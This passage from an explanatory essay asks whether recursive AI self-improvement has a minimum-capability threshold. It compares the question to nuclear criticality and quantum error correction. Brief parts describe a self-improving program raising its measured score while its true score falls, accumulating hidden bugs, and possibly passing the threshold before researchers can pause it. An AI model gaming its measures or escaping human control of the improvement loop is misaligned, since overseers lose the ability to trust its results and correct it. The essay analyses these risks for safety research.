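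exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²),

or about 1 in 3,000. This holds whatever the tasks are, so nobody has to describe them.

The premise that future tasks will resemble the tests could fail, for example if people give an improved program harder work. The score also has to measure the right thing. Wang (2018), in *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, analyses self-improvement with an ideal score function and concedes that a practical one may be biased, noisy or inconsistent. More tests reduce the effect of noise but not of bias.

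### Programs that nobody can predict

A process is computationally irreducible if there is no quicker way to learn its outcome than to go through its steps. Yampolskiy lists irreducibility among the obstacles to self-improvement because an agent "cannot predict what it will think without thinking it first".

We can prove one version of this claim, which is that no predictor can forecast the output of every program in half the time the program takes to run. Suppose a predictor needed only half a million steps to work out what any program will have printed by its millionth step. We could then write a program that runs the predictor on the program's own text and prints something other than the forecast. This program would finish well before its millionth step, so the forecast would be wrong.

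The argument leaves many programs easy to predict. You don't have to run the delay-removing program to know that it will have no delay after a million runs. But a program that writes new code every night is probably much less predictable, and there may be no quick way to work out what its fiftieth successor will look like.

A theorem about the minimum doesn't need that much detail, because a bound can hold even when exact prediction fails. Suppose the nightly program starts with 600 problems solved out of 1,000 and keeps an edit only if its score rises. It can keep at most 400 edits, whatever they are. Suppose also that every version with a score below 1,000 has at least a 1% chance each night of finding an edit that raises it. Then the program needs at most 40,000 nights on average to solve all 1,000 problems, because it makes at most 400 improvements and each takes at most 100 nights on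 average. Percolation theorems similarly give the probability of an infinite network without predicting which pipes belong to it.

The 1% would most likely have to come from measurement. But irreducibility also makes measurement harder. If people run a program for a hundred generations, they learn what happened in those hundred. To infer anything about the next hundred, they have to assume that some regularity continues, such as a minimum chance of success each night, and a theorem could start from the same assumption.

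### How quickly research gets harder

Applying Burtsev's threshold requires values for the realised gain from AI and the hardening *σ*. These values can't be deduced by logic alone, and past data haven't determined them either, since estimates of research returns fall on both sides of 1.

In 2025, researchers who had made such estimates called for experiments to improve on them. They pointed out that the usual measures of research effort miss a lot. Counting papers on language, for example, leaves out residual connections, shortcuts between the layers of a neural network that came to language models from computer vision. Computing power matters even more. If it accounts for two-thirds of research effort and the stock of computers stays fixed, every estimate of the returns shrinks to a third of its value, which puts all of theirs below 1.

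They proposed experiments on three questions:

- How much progress comes from better data? Researchers could train models with old and new algorithms on old and new data and compare the results. If data accounts for most of the gains, AI that only invents algorithms will speed up progress less.
- How much does a shortage of computing power hold research back? One could give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and see how many improvements each group finds.
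- Do improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones? If they do, researchers can find them with much less computing power.

Randomly assigning computing budgets could show how much of research effort computing power accounts for. Suppose half the teams get ten times as much computing power as the others. In the simplest model, they will progress 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, times as fast if computing power accounts for two-thirds of research effort, but only about twice as fast if it accounts for 30%. That share could decide whether improvements compound. With a fixed stock of computers, estimated returns of 1.6 would fall to about 0.5 if the share is two-thirds, but only to 1.1 if it is 30%. TasteVal couldn't measure the share because it gave every researcher the same computing limits.

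The researchers don't expect experiments to settle the question. Testing whether an improvement works at the largest scale takes a training run at that scale, which few organisations can afford, and even with the results, the model that uses them may still be flawed. One reader suggested studying the tasks AI would have to take over and what stops it from doing them, such as needing too many examples to learn from.

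Theory still matters because it determines which measurements are relevant. Burtsev points out that a steeply rising benchmark score can't answer the question, because one has to measure the gain and the hardening over several development cycles.

Sometimes it can be proved that further improvement gets harder. One example is sorting a list by comparing two items at a time. A list of 1,000 items can be in 1000! orders, and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain. Any program that sorts this way therefore needs at least 8,530 comparisons for some lists. Merge sort, a well-known method, never needs more than 8,977, so no amount of intelligence can cut its worst case by more than about 5%. But this limit applies to one narrow task, and there is no similar theorem for AI research as a whole.

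### What experiments can miss

The claim that self-improvement requires some minimum intelligence covers every program below that level, including programs nobody has written. Experiments can refute the claim with a single success below that level, but they can't prove it, however many programs fail. On Countdown, for example, Llama looked too weak to match Qwen until researchers trained it on a few examples of better habits.

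Results also may not carry over to new designs. Most current experiments change the scaffold around a fixed language model. A minimum found in these experiments might not apply to a program that redesigns its own network, which would have different changes available and a different chance of finding good ones. In Burtsev's model, a new architecture can also change the critical level of capability.

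Even a successful run may be misleading. *The Self-Improvement Problem* proves that a program can raise its measured score in every round while its true score falls. Testing every edit in a limited set can guarantee that the measured score improves, but not that the measure is right. Yampolskiy worries about bugs that do no harm at first. Tests are unlikely to catch them, so they could build up over many generations until the program makes serious mistakes, perhaps including some in judging its successors.

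An experiment to find the threshold might also cross it. In Burtsev's model, improvements begin to compound before anyone can see progress speeding up. Suppose difficulty alone would shrink a head start at a rate of 1 a year, and a gain takes half a year to start helping with research. A head start then takes about 21 years to double at a feedback ratio of 1.05, and about 2.4 years at 1.5. Researchers who raised the ratio gradually and waited for visible acceleration could therefore be well past the threshold before they noticed. The slow start would give them time to stop, provided they still controlled the loop. Yampolskiy hoped that people could program a seed AI to improve itself up to a certain level and then wait for instructions, but he left open whether the process can be paused.

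It may be possible to estimate the threshold from measurements made below it. Enrico Fermi's group did this in 1942 as they built the first nuclear reactor layer by layer. They used neutron counts to calculate a quantity that would reach zero at the critical size, so they could predict when the reactor would become critical. The feedback ratio *R* allows a similar calculation. When *R* is below 1, feedback eventually speeds up progress by a factor of 1/(1 − *R*). The inverse of this factor, 1 − *R*, reaches zero at the threshold. If three successive AI systems sped up progress by factors of 1.25, 1.67 and 2.5, then 1 − *R* would fall from 0.8 to 0.6 to 0.4, and two more steps of the same size would reach the threshold.

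This method needs both the formula and the measurements. It could fail if a discovery suddenly raised *R*, or if researchers moved on to the next system before the speed-up had settled.

### The quantum error-correction threshold

Quantum computing has a threshold that took both proof and experiment to establish. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are prone to error. In 2024 the best machines made about one error in a thousand operations, while many applications need fewer than one in ten billion. Error correction spreads the information in one logical qubit over many physical ones, so the machine can detect and undo errors. But the extra qubits and operations introduce more errors, so correction helps only if the physical error rate is below the threshold.

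Several groups proved in the 1990s that a tolerable error rate exists. Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill, in *Quantum accuracy threshold for concatenated distance-3 codes* (2005), proved a version for codes that can correct one error at a time. A corrected operation then fails only if at least two faults combine in a harmful way. Suppose there are 10,000 pairs of places in the circuit where two faults would do this, and each place has a fault with probability *ε*. The chance of failure is at most about

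10,000 × *ε*²,

which is less than *ε* if *ε* is below 1 in 10,000. Engineers can then apply the same correction to the corrected operations, and repeat this as often as they like. A fault rate of 1 in 20,000 becomes 1 in 40,000, then 1 in 160,000, then 1 in 2.56 million.

The basic form of the theorem assumes that faults occur independently and that the computer can carry out many operations at once and replace used qubits with fresh ones. Aliferis and colleagues also proved versions that allow faults to be correlated in space and time, so a theorem of this kind can hold under weaker assumptions about the environment.

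Researchers used a computer to count harmful combinations of errors and proved that the threshold, the error rate below which quantum computing can be made reliable, is at least 0.00273%. Higher error rates might also be tolerable. Emanuel Knill had already estimated from numerical calculations that rates of up to about 3% were tolerable, over a thousand times higher than the proved bound. Engineers who relied only on that bound would have aimed for far better hardware than they probably needed.

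Later experiments used a different scheme, the surface code, to which neither figure directly applies. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) simulated this code in eight sizes, with 100,000 runs at each size and error rate. Larger codes had fewer errors when the physical error rate was below about 0.7% to 0.8%. Other noise models and decoding methods give thresholds from about 0.7% to 1.1%.

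Two years earlier, Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024) had tested real devices in *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*. They built codes of distance 3, 5 and 7. A code with a greater distance uses more qubits and can correct more errors. Each increase of two in the distance reduced the logical error rate by a factor of 2.14. The largest code used 101 qubits and kept its information 2.4 times as long as its best single qubit did. According to *Awesome Quantum Computing Experiments* (2025), increasing the distance from 3 to 5 in an earlier experiment had reduced the error rate only from 3.028% to 2.914%. Google's researchers also added errors on purpose and found the point at which larger codes stopped helping.

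Google's researchers also found errors that the basic theorem could not have predicted. To look for rare errors, they ran a simpler code for 20 billion cycles. The error rate should have kept falling exponentially as this code grew, but it levelled off at about one in ten billion. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit around 30 neighbouring qubits, and the researchers did not know why. Theorems that allow correlated faults could cover such bursts only if people knew the bursts' size and frequency.

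Experiment could not have replaced the theorem either. Testing a device with a distance of 7 can't show that codes of every size will keep working for arbitrarily long computations, which the theorem proves for the codes it covers, as long as its assumptions about noise hold.

The comparison with self-improvement fails in two ways. Researchers don't agree on a scale of intelligence, whereas an error rate, like the probability in percolation, is a number with an agreed meaning. Lowering the noise also never makes error correction worse, but a more capable program may have code that is harder to improve.

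The proof also relies on every level of correction having the same structure as the one below, so an argument about one level extends to all of them. But successive self-improving programs may have little in common, and a method that produced one good successor may not produce the next. Error correction also has a known goal, to preserve the information, whereas a self-improving program has to find something better than what it has, and a verifier has to recognise that it is better.

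Finally, engineers can safely cross the threshold in both directions as often as they like by adding noise to a quantum computer and removing it. Researchers can restore an old version of a program, but they can't take back the methods it discovered once other people are using them.
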